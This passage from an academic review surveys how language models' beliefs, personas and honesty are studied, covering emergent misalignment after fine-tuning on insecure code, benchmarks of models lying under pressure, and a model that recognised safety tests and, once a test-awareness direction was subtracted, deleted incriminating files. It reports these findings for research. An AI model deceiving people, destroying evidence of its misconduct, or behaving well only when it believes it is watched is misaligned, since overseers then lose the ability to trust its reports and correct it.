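In the main test, the researchers estimated z from a model's three likelihood reports and used it to predict the model's thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions on about a hundred cases set aside in each domain. One measure was the concordance index, the share of pairs of cases ordered correctly, on which guessing scores 0.5. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower because their decisions followed z only loosely. By Dennett's criterion, both groups show the pattern, but with much more noise in the less capable models.

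A harder test used kinds of prompt that the fitted formula had never covered. The researchers replaced the separate values of a and b with two numbers, α and β, that applied to all three presentations:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(t)]

Here t is the threshold that the prompt implies, such as 20% for the bet above. They could then fit the formula to thresholds and costs and predict bets, or fit it to patients and Werewolf and predict judgements about experiments. For the most capable models, the formula still ranked cases almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation, even when both the domain and the presentation were new. Predictions for weaker models became much less accurate.

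Some of the weaker models also gave outwardly contradictory answers, often needing to be surer of the disease to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. Smolin and Wilder don't conclude that these models have no beliefs, because the models' answers to each version still rose with z. We wouldn't conclude that a person has no opinion about an event because she calls it 60% likely but turns down a favourable bet on it. These discrepancies largely disappeared in the strongest model, whose single numerical probability estimate was also a good measure of z. For the best models, that one answer had over 90% of the predictive power of all the others combined.

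### Why the choices have to move in one direction

A single number can store any amount of information. If z is written in binary, each digit can record one of the thirteen decisions, so that 0.1011… means yes, no, yes, yes and so on. If the formula for each decision could read its own digit, z would reproduce every answer of any model, however erratic, and calling z a belief would explain nothing. Sutter and colleagues proved a similar result about the inside of networks, where an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm.

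Smolin and Wilder prevent this by requiring the chance of a yes to rise steadily with z. If the model's choices contained no randomness, each decision could switch only once, from no to yes, as z rises from 0 to 1, so the thirteen decisions could form at most 14 sets of answers. Without the restriction, they could form 2¹³, or 8,192. A model whose answers were unrelated to one another would almost never produce one of the 14. The restriction comes from decision theory, which implies that someone who prefers to screen sick patients should become more willing to screen as she becomes surer that the patient is sick.

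The researchers also tried two looser versions. One used two hidden numbers for each case, which might have revealed a tendency such as a general readiness to answer yes. The other replaced the formula with flexible curves that still had to rise with z. Neither predicted the answers noticeably better. The researchers also checked whether z left anything out. If it didn't, patients with the same z should have the same chance of disease whether or not the model decided to screen them. A difference would mean that the decision reflected something about the patient that z had missed. For highly capable models, this leftover information was below 5% on the researchers' measure.

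### What good predictions leave open

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could believe all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. Block's machine would pass their test if its programmers had filled in the table consistently. So would a short program, at least in the medical domain, if it calculated each patient's risk and compared it with the threshold in the prompt. An interpretationist can say that such a program has a very thin kind of belief, much as Chalmers allows that a thermostat represents the temperature. But the program lacks breadth, since it couldn't answer questions about werewolves. The transfer between domains is therefore better evidence than the high scores within any one of them.

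Every prompt also told the model to write out its reasoning before answering. A capable model could have estimated the probability afresh each time and then applied the instruction. The sixteen answers would agree because sixteen similar calculations gave similar results, and not because the model had held one opinion throughout. The researchers looked into this with two of the models by having them write five different pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases and then sampling five probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variation between estimates for the same case depended on which reasoning came before. A belief in their sense therefore belongs partly to the model and partly to a particular conversation. (Philosophers disagree about whether such a belief belongs to the model at all or to the persona it has adopted.)

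The study provides less evidence about desires. The prompts set the models' goals, such as gaining points or catching sick patients, so the experiment tested whether models act on their estimates when given a goal. It covered only one-off questions with two possible answers, and the prompts gave the models no reason to hide their opinions. A model trying to deceive its questioner might report 10% and choose its actions to match, and an observer who saw only its answers would infer a z of about 0.1. Tests that define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's beliefs therefore need a measure of belief that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

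### Looking for propositions

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that interpretability researchers should look for propositions, which are complete thoughts that can be true or false, as well as concepts. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The model's attitude to the proposition also matters, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one whose goal is to start a war. The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet shows that the bridge is somehow involved in the computation, but not what the model takes to be true of the bridge.

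Chalmers calls the project propositional interpretability. Its long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's most important attitudes as they change. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and then the goal of making that move. He traces the idea to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Donald Davidson had set the same problem a year earlier but allowed only facts about behaviour. Lewis admitted that his version was not a real-life task because nobody has all the physical facts about a person, but researchers do have nearly all the corresponding facts about a neural network.

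They still need principles for getting from those facts to beliefs. Chalmers finds two in philosophical theories of humans and animals. Under the first, based on information, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with. Under the second, based on use, what a state represents depends on how the system uses it in later processing and behaviour. He thinks neither is enough alone, because correlation works well for perception but poorly for abstract ideas such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open.

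In causal tracing, researchers give a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and scramble the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer outputs "Paris". They then restore the original activations piece by piece to see which ones bring "Paris" back. Meng and colleagues used this method to find an important middle layer, then altered it so that the model output "Rome". The altered model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "The Eiffel Tower". Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome would presumably do both, so the researchers had changed something narrower than a belief.

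Probes test what information a network's activations carry. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that probes could read the state of the board from its activations, for example whether there was a black piece on square e4. When they changed the activations to those for a white piece, the network made moves that suited a white piece, which is evidence that it also uses this information.

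Such a probe can detect only the proposition that researchers trained it on. Feng and colleagues got further in 2024 by building propositions from their parts. One probe picked out names in a text, another picked out countries, and a third matched the names to the countries, so together they could identify the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. This is still far from a thought log, because the researchers had to choose the kinds of fact in advance. Most of the work Chalmers reviews also concerns belief or knowledge. Researchers have made much less progress on reading a system's goals, which people most want to know if they fear the system may be dangerous.

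### The early belief probes

The first attempts to read a language model's beliefs from its activations went wrong. In 2022, Burns and colleagues looked for a pattern in the activations that gave opposite values to a statement and its negation, without using labels for which statements were true. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on labelled statements, such as "Paris is the capital of France" (true) and "Penguins can fly" (false), and reported high accuracy.

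Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained no negations. When they added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly chance. Training the probes on other negated sentences didn't solve the problem. The method of Burns and colleagues was also fragile. These results showed that the probes had not found a general representation of truth.

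Researchers can only label statements about settled facts as true or false, and in these statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to check online and widely believed. A probe trained on them therefore can't distinguish "true" from "what most people in the West believe". In the terms of the essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the probe finds a vehicle (the internal pattern) but doesn't establish its content (what the pattern stands for).

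### Four requirements

Herrmann and Levinstein responded by proposing four requirements that a pattern in a model should meet to count as a belief. A pattern can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that a pattern treated as a belief should usually be right about things the model ought to know. Without accuracy, the belief couldn't help explain why the model performs so well. Someone learning an unknown language from a native speaker also starts by assuming that the speaker is right about simple matters, such as whether it is raining, and leaves harder ones, such as monetary policy, for later.

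Coherence requires the pattern to respect logic and meaning. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident both that it is and that it isn't.

Uniformity requires the same pattern to work across subjects, so that researchers can find it using facts about cities and then apply it to claims about a job applicant. Finally, the model has to use the pattern to produce its answers. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, a model that had been using that belief might advise someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper instead of an umbrella.

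The requirement that a model use its beliefs is the hardest to check. A model can use true beliefs to inform people or to mislead them, so we can't tell what outputs a belief should lead to without knowing the model's goals. A belief may also affect only some outputs. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, for example, the model's information about a passage's language affected some outputs and not others.

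These requirements partly reflect what researchers need. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that the uniformity requirement is pragmatic, because a model could track the truth in a piecemeal way that nobody could decode. They also require accuracy where a philosopher might prefer reasonableness, because accuracy is easier to test. A pattern that fails these requirements might therefore exist in the model but be useless to researchers.

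In 2023, Marks and Tegmark had already tried to fix the earlier probes by checking how they handled negation and other logical combinations. They also intervened on the activations, which made their models worse at judging whether statements were true, as expected under the requirement of use. But the truth direction seemed to differ even between closely related sets of statements, such as positive and negative statements about cities. One of their explanations was that models use separate features to represent truth for different types of statement.

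If that is right, a single network realises belief in more than one way. Kim would ask why a generalisation about the model's beliefs about cities should then hold for its beliefs about medicine. Smolin and Wilder's results partly answer this. A formula fitted in two domains predicted a capable model's choices in the third, which suggests that the model's estimates affect its choices in similar ways whatever the subject, even if it stores them differently.

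Their results also weaken one of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons for looking inside models. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein thought that bets, the standard way of measuring human beliefs, wouldn't work on language models because the models can't receive money and may not care about it. Two years later, the strongest models responded consistently to bets for imaginary points. Amodei's reason for looking inside, that a model might hide what it believes, still applies.

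Smolin and Wilder suggest that researchers can use behavioural studies to decide what to look for in the activations. Researchers could search for a direction that tracks z across many cases, shift the activations along it, and see whether all sixteen answers change together. Block's machine has no such direction, and changing one entry in its table would change only the conversations that use that entry.

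## Explaining behaviour by personas and character traits, 2025 to 2026

Unlike a belief about one patient, a character trait can explain a model's answers on unrelated subjects. If we learn that an accountant is dishonest, for example, we also start to doubt her job references and her excuses for being late. In 2025, researchers found that training a language model on one subject can change its answers on many others, roughly as if its character had changed.

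### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, finished models on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw the user hadn't asked for. The models learned to write insecure code and also began to express hostility to humans, recommend violence and give deceptive advice in response to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 50% of the evaluation questions, compared with 0% for models trained on secure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and it didn't arise when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

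Emergent misalignment can occur without training on code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o at OpenAI on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects, and found the effect each time. Correct answers on the same subjects didn't cause it. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

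The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model and the data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) put Betley's questions to a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, and only 4.5% of its answers were both coherent and misaligned.

### What a list of weight changes leaves out

Anyone who has both versions of a model can subtract the old weights from the new ones and get a complete list of what fine-tuning changed. The list can be surprisingly simple. Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, notes that a rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. Such an adapter changes a layer's weights W to

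W′ = W + b aᵀ

where a and b are lists of numbers. If the layer receives the activations x, its output changes by (a·x) b. The adapter pushes the activations along a single direction, b, and the size of the push depends on how far x extends along a.

Someone who knows a and b exactly still can't tell from them whether the model will now recommend a Ponzi scheme. To predict which answers will change without testing every question, they have to know what b represents in the rest of the network, which is an intermediate-level claim. A description of the training data doesn't help much either. As Wang and colleagues point out, few people would have guessed that training a model on "producing insecure code" would result in it "being generally evil".

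Knowing which weights changed does help to predict how far the change will spread. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject, then measured how often each model gave such answers about that subject and about others. The two rates followed

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into standard deviations, so that 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. For each pair of subjects, one line fitted all five models well. A line fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth less reliably, especially for unsafe answers.

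The slope β for do-it-yourself advice was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers on medical advice, and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. If a model gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 16% of do-it-yourself questions, further training that raised the medical rate to 84% would raise the do-it-yourself rate to about 36% with a slope of 0.63, but only 26% with a slope of 0.37. Stronger penalties on large weights, a standard way of limiting what a model learns, made little difference to the slope.

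An engineer who wants to contain unsafe behaviour can use this result without any theory of personas. But the researchers chose "unsafe" as the category to count, and the line doesn't explain why unsafe medical advice leads to unsafe do-it-yourself advice.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models learn to simulate many characters during pre-training, when they are trained to predict text from books, forums and other documents. For example, to continue a story in which Linda asks David for a reference and David secretly wants the same job, a model has to represent what each of them wants. Post-training, which turns the model into a product, then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose replies users read. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute goals and values to the Assistant even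 if it doesn't make sense to attribute them to the network, just as David has ambitions that the story's author may not share.

For a training example with request x and answer y, their theory asks what sort of character would say y in response to x. It predicts that training on the example will make the Assistant more like that character. In the strictest version, training works like updating on evidence by Bayes' rule. The probability that the Assistant is character c becomes

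P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) P(y | x, c)

With invented numbers, suppose that x is an ordinary coding request and y contains a security flaw:

| Character | Chance of adding the flaw | Probability before training | After one example | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful assistant | 0.1% | 97% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| Careless programmer | 10% | 2% | 25% | 7% |
| Malicious programmer | 50% | 1% | 63% | 93% |

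The examples contain nothing about money or politics. But the malicious programmer would answer questions about those subjects differently from the careful assistant, so the model's answers change too.

Now suppose the user explicitly asks for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class. All three characters would probably write it. If each does so 90% of the time, the common factor cancels and the probabilities stay at 97%, 2% and 1%. Marks and colleagues report that models trained with such requests don't become broadly misaligned, even though the code in the answers is the same. They compare this technique, called inoculation prompting, to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which doesn't teach the child to bully.

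The calculation predicts the direction of the change better than its speed. By Bayes' rule, a few unrequested flaws should rule out the careful assistant persona even if most examples are sound. But when Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, they saw only mild misalignment with 75% insecure code. With health advice, 25% incorrect examples were enough to cause misalignment. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version of this account somewhat too strong.

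Marks and colleagues also apply the theory to stranger results. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also says that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. Another model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When researchers told it to respond as Pangolin, it applied this fact about the character and answered in German, although its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Researchers already knew about most of these results when the theory was published, so the results show that it can explain a variety of findings but don't test whether it can predict new ones.

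### Persona features and persona vectors

If the theory is right, fine-tuning should strengthen the model's existing representations of characters. Wang and colleagues looked for these representations by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on part of GPT-4o's pre-training data. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen the most. They then steered the model with each feature, keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less, and found the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

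The strongest of the ten features responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o's activations produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The researchers could distinguish every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one by the rise in this feature alone. It also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Several of the other features represented sarcasm. Models trained on absurdly bad advice activated a feature for sarcasm in fiction more than those trained on subtly bad advice, and gave more satirical answers.

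Sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, a task where researchers knew what they were looking for. Wang and colleagues, who didn't know what they were looking for, report making faster progress with a sparse autoencoder than with simpler methods.

They also found emergent misalignment in o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, when they rewarded it for incorrect answers. A reward only scores the model's answers and provides no bad text to imitate, which suggests that the model already had a representation of the misaligned character. Its written reasoning sometimes described the model as having a "bad boy" persona.

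Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic began with traits instead of fine-tuned models. As Beckmann and Butlin describe it, they used contrasting prompts to find directions for traits such as evil and sycophancy, much as Zou and colleagues had done for honesty. These directions, called persona vectors, predicted how fine-tuning would change the model's personality, and steering with them changed it in the same way. This supports the theory because vectors found with prompts also applied to changes caused by training.

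Research by Lu and colleagues suggests that relatively few such directions matter. They had three openly available models play 275 roles, such as analyst, ghost and bohemian, and averaged the activations for each role. Four directions accounted for 70% of the variation between roles in one model, eight in another and nineteen in the third. In all three, the main direction ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like demon and nomad. It also had a similar effect in the models before post-training.

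Some of the behavioural evidence may be less solid. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all of the misalignment from one model with about 120 examples of secure code, which suggested that the original persona was easy to restore. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found similarly quick recoveries, but traced them largely to a difference in the length of the training answers. Once the lengths matched, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. If answer length also largely explains the quick recovery that Wang and colleagues found, that recovery is poor evidence that the original persona was still there to be restored.

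### Whether the persona explains the direction

Steering shows that the toxic persona direction causes harmful answers, but not why a single direction affects advice about money, health and politics together. Marks and colleagues explain that such answers tend to come from the same sort of character in the model's training texts. On this view, the persona explains why the direction has such varied effects.

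Researchers based the persona label on the documents in which the feature was active, and those documents were not answers from the misaligned models. This is the best reply to a sceptic who suggests that training happened to produce a feature with many harmful effects, and that researchers called it a persona because the effects reminded them of a villain. If the sceptic were right, the label would add nothing to a list of the effects.

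Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona feature led it to recommend more crimes without making it less accurate, while steering it with a sarcasm feature did make it less accurate. No single feature produced the same mixture of faults as any of the fine-tuned models. Beckmann and Butlin therefore suggest that a persona corresponds to a region in a space of several directions, rather than to a single direction, and that the model tends to settle in this region and is hard to move out of it. They consider the evidence for this incomplete. In their account, the directions explain how a small change in the weights can affect so many answers, but the persona is still needed to describe what those answers have in common.

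### An easier solution for training to find

Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues offer a different explanation that doesn't depend on characters. In Li and colleagues' summary, they argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment confined to one task. The rank-1 adapter shows why this could be true. To give bad advice only on medical questions, it would need a vector a for which a·x is large on those questions and close to zero on all others. Giving bad advice on everything doesn't require this distinction, and a training set of only medical questions never penalises it. Beckmann and Butlin report evidence from Turner's group that training reduces error faster by moving the model along persona vectors than by teaching it the narrow behaviour.

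This explanation is compatible with much of the persona selection model. It accounts for why training produces a general change rather than a narrow one, but it assumes that the AI model has a direction for harmful answers in general, and the persona selection model explains where that direction came from. The two accounts differ on whether the effect of training depends on what an answer implies about the character who gives it, or only on how easily training can fit the answer.

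Li and colleagues also reject an evil persona as the explanation for emergent misalignment. They took 822 prompts that a model could answer harmfully and measured how far each prompt's activations in the original model were from the average activations for the fine-tuning prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the fine-tuned models answered the closer prompts more harmfully, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment spreads outward from its training data, whereas a general change of persona would affect all prompts.

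The correlation is probably weaker than it looks, because it was calculated from scores averaged over up to 20 prompts at a time and reported for the layer that gave the best result. Prompts close to the advice datasets, though not those close to the insecure code, also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room to be harmful. A defender of the persona account could reply that people's characters also show more in some situations than in others.

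Other results in the same study are harder for that defender to explain. In an Olmo model, the misalignment direction from bad medical advice had almost nothing in common with the one from insecure code. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from it raised them to 15.3%. So these datasets did not strengthen one evil persona. Marks and colleagues allow for several characters, but proposing a new character for each dataset explains little unless researchers can identify the character before they see the model's answers.

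Training on unpopular but harmless tastes also causes emergent misalignment. One dataset includes an assistant with "a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos". In a Qwen model, training on this dataset produced a direction very similar to the one from bad medical advice. Li and colleagues attribute the similarity to the conversational format that the two datasets share. When they rewrote advice as code or code as advice, keeping the content the same, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average.

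The apparently strong evidence for the persona account from inoculation prompting has an alternative explanation. A model that is already likely to write insecure code on request has little to learn from examples of this, so training may change it less. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could choose examples to which the model initially assigns equally low probability, some with prompts that make the bad answer acceptable and some without. If misalignment appeared only without such prompts, the implied character would matter. If it appeared equally in both groups, the amount of learning would be the better explanation.

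Researchers could also change the characters in the pre-training texts. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and colleagues, who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI systems made the assistant behave worse, while descriptions of well-behaved systems improved its behaviour. A more direct test would be to pre-train a small model on texts in which people who write insecure code are usually kind. The persona selection model predicts that fine-tuning the small model on insecure code would do much less harm. A supporter of the other account could reply that the new texts had changed which solution was easiest to find, but would then be using the characters to explain why.

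### Whether anything acts besides the Assistant

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour their theory covers. They describe two extremes. On the "operating system" view, the network only runs a simulation, and all goals belong to the characters in it. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant to achieve them. An intermediate possibility is that a simple mechanism selects which persona appears.

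Such a mechanism could deceive people without any persona lying. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developer trains it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to answer as Bob on that subject and as Alice on every other. Bob is sincere when he says he doesn't know, and Alice is never asked. Someone who studied each persona's beliefs and values would find no dishonesty, and so would miss that the system as a whole is deceptive.

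One experiment tests whether the Assistant's preferences affect text outside its own replies. The researchers wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks. Heads meant a harmless problem about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the user would report the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many such messages, the pre-trained version mostly gave each outcome about a 50% chance. If the Assistant were only a character who appears on its own turns, its preferences should not have affected how the model continued the user's message.

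Nguyen repeated the test on open models with 400 messages, balanced to cancel out any bias towards the word "heads" or the task mentioned first. Qwen 2.5 14B gave the harmless outcome an average probability of 83%, but Llama 3.1 8B gave it only 54%. Fine-tuning the Llama model on bad advice about sports or finance lowered this to about 42%, although the user requests in the training examples were all ordinary. The more strongly a model's direct answers disfavoured a harmful task, the more that task tended to shift the coin-flip probabilities.

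Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may leak into all of the model's text, which would fit the operating system view. But training may also have given the network itself preferences. Nguyen's results don't distinguish between these explanations, and Nguyen proposes training models to have distinctly different characters and checking whether the coin flips follow the new character's preferences.

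### Which entity has the traits

Even if traits belong to a persona, it is unclear what has them. One model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and a single conversation may move between data centres. Beckmann and Butlin think there are three serious candidates. The first is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. The second is the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. The third is the set of mechanisms in the model that produce a given persona. On this third view, the same individual would appear in every conversation where that persona was active.

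Beckmann and Butlin argue for the virtual instance partly from the way attention works. At each step, attention heads retrieve information stored at earlier tokens, so a model's successive steps in a conversation are connected by more than the transcript, which some critics say is the only connection. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a line of verse to rhyme with "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the line began, although the word was not yet in the transcript, and it influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. If another model took over in the middle of the line, it would have to work out its own plan from the words so far and might choose a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation which switches models contains more than one mind, if it contains any. Chalmers prefers to count it as a single continuing thread.

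Personas can change within a conversation, which complicates using them to explain behaviour. Lu and colleagues led Qwen 3 32B, step by step, into claiming to be conscious. Beckmann and Butlin then edited the information the model had stored from its earlier replies, shifting it slightly towards the ordinary assistant but leaving the transcript unchanged. When asked who it was, the unedited model answered "ghost in the machine" all ten times, and the edited model answered "language model" all ten times. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a persona persists partly because the model uses its own past activations.

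An interpretationist has a reason to favour personas, because the beliefs and desires of the ordinary assistant don't predict what the model says after such a shift. The strongest objection is that the new persona keeps access to everything stored under the old one, including its plans. If a brain injury changed someone's personality but left her memories intact, we wouldn't usually say she had become a second person. Beckmann and Butlin leave the choice open. If traits belong to the persona in one part of a conversation, calling a model honest can explain its answers only while its honest persona is active, and we need a separate explanation of what keeps that persona active.

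## Which concepts evaluators and overseers rely on, 2025 to 2026

People who decide whether to release an AI system must judge its behaviour as well as explain it. Someone who thinks honesty explains nothing about a model's answers may still have to certify that the model is honest. Many standards for these judgements mention lying, deception or motive, so evaluators need measurements that fit those concepts.

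### Lying as a contradiction of belief

A false statement isn't a lie if the speaker believes it. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) criticise developers for presenting tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty. A model that learns more facts will do better on such a test even if it becomes no more honest. The benchmark therefore compares a model's statement (S) with its belief (B), and its belief with the truth (T). The model is inaccurate if B ≠ T. It lies if S ≠ B and it intends the receiver to believe S.

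In 2020, the poverty rate in the United States was 11.4%. A model that believes this and writes "4%" in a press statement is lying if it intends readers to believe the figure. A model that believes the rate was 4% is honest but wrong if it writes "4%", and lying if it writes "11.4%" to please an editor, even though that figure is correct. A test of accuracy alone would fail the honest model and pass the one that lied by writing "11.4%".

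Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples includes a human-written pressure prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a grant proposal. To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask it about the same fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no questions, they add two questions about related facts. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief. Another language model then classifies each reply by the position it takes, or as evasive, and a program compares the positions.

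Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose results they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 27% of examples, and Grok 2 most often, on 63%. No model gave an explicitly honest answer more than 46% of the time. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

Part of that fall may come from the scoring. The honesty score is the share of examples on which the model did not lie, so it includes evasive answers and cases where the model had no belief. Larger models answer the neutral questions more consistently, so they have more beliefs to contradict. If a small model has a clear belief in 50% of cases and a large one in 90%, and both lie in half of those cases, the small model lies in 25% of all cases and the large one in 45%.

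Later models score much higher on Scale Labs' *MASK*, a public leaderboard that uses 500 of the examples. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95% with extended reasoning on. But evasion and lack of belief make up roughly 25% to 35% of results across models, so a 95% score could consist of 65% honest answers and 30% evasions. The forum post that announced *The MASK Benchmark* acknowledges that the evaluation also counts lies of omission as evasion, although they too manipulate what a user believes.

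To decide which changes in a model's answer count as lying, the researchers had to consider what the model believed at the time. They measured whether its answer under pressure differed from its answers without pressure. An opponent of the evaluative claim could describe that comparison without mentioning belief, because it involves only outputs. But the researchers also left out prompts that claim to offer new evidence, because a model that changes its mind on new evidence isn't lying, even though its answer changes in that case too.

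The benchmark's designers chose scenarios in which a false answer could plausibly mislead someone, and treated that as enough without measuring intent. A model that drafts a misleading statement for a client may intend to deceive the public, or it may be playing the role its instructions describe. Williams and colleagues list as an open question whether the most advanced models have the mental states that lying requires. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that models contradict themselves under pressure, but weaker evidence that they lie.

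### Reasons instead of mechanisms

People who ask for an explanation of an automated decision often want to know whether it was justified. Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that this usually requires giving reasons rather than describing the mechanism. When a town council bans tall buildings, for example, residents ask what persuaded the majority, such as a belief that the ban would protect the area's parks, and not how the councillors' brains produced the decision. Zerilli thinks that when a machine takes over a person's job, we should by default expect the same kind of explanation from it. The explanation is often good enough if it is brief enough to understand and predicts the system's decisions much better than chance.

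One of his examples is a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. We can say that it believed snow indicated a wolf, and anyone who knows what a wolf is can see that this is a bad reason. A complete record of the network's weights wouldn't change that judgement. Similarly, a prisoner who learns that a risk-scoring tool counted his Hispanic heritage against him knows enough to challenge its decision.

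Zerilli accepts that an explanation without beliefs or desires would do just as well if it were equally brief and predictive. "It detects snow" is such an explanation. His argument therefore supports intermediate-level concepts in general more than it supports mental ones.

Critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin object that explanations of this kind may not be faithful to how a system computes its answers. Zerilli replies that an explanation can be highly simplified as long as it tracks the system's behaviour. He gives the example of a tool that uses age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race, and an explanation of its behaviour that cites race itself. He thinks this explanation would be somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it would reveal the correlation. But an engineer who acted on it would look for a race variable to delete and find none. A court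 that treats the use of race differently from the use of something correlated with race would also need to know which one the tool had used.

The explanation also has to predict the cases that matter. "It refuses because the request is for fraud" fits nearly all of the invented model's test results but fails for most of its customers. Zerilli limits his argument to systems trained on labelled examples, which he considers too simple to have deceptive motives, so we can assume that they act in good faith. This assumption is not safe for a language model. A language model can also be wrong about the reasons for its own answers without being deceptive, as Claude 3.5 Haiku was when it explained how it did addition.

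Zerilli also names situations that call for a deeper explanation. One is a correlation that makes no sense by itself. For example, a medical system might link asthma to a better chance of recovering from pneumonia, and a doctor would need to know that hospitals treat asthma patients more aggressively. Another is a malfunction that engineers want to prevent. Safety testing before a release has much the same purpose, so brief reasons that fit past decisions may not be enough for it.

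### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic gave it 100 invented scenarios in which it worked alone and had an opportunity to do wrong for its own benefit, for example by deleting evidence of its misconduct. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that it took a misaligned action in none of them. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had done so in about 11%. Someone who saw only these rates would conclude that the problem had almost disappeared. (Zero cases in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.)

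In more than 80% of the scenarios, the model wrote that it seemed to be in a test. The transcripts couldn't show whether it behaved well because it recognised the test or would have behaved equally well anyway.

The researchers first used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations early and late in post-training. On these scenarios, the feature that increased most responded to fake or suspicious content. They then subtracted fourteen directions, one at a time, while the model worked through the scenarios. Ten were features related to fakery, fiction or simulation, and the other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real.

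Subtracting any of the fourteen directions made the model mention a test less often. Subtracting some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions, usually to between 1% and 5% and at most to 8% or 9%. In one scenario, the unaltered model refused to delete incriminating files. When the researchers subtracted a direction for being tested, the model did its routine work and then deleted them.

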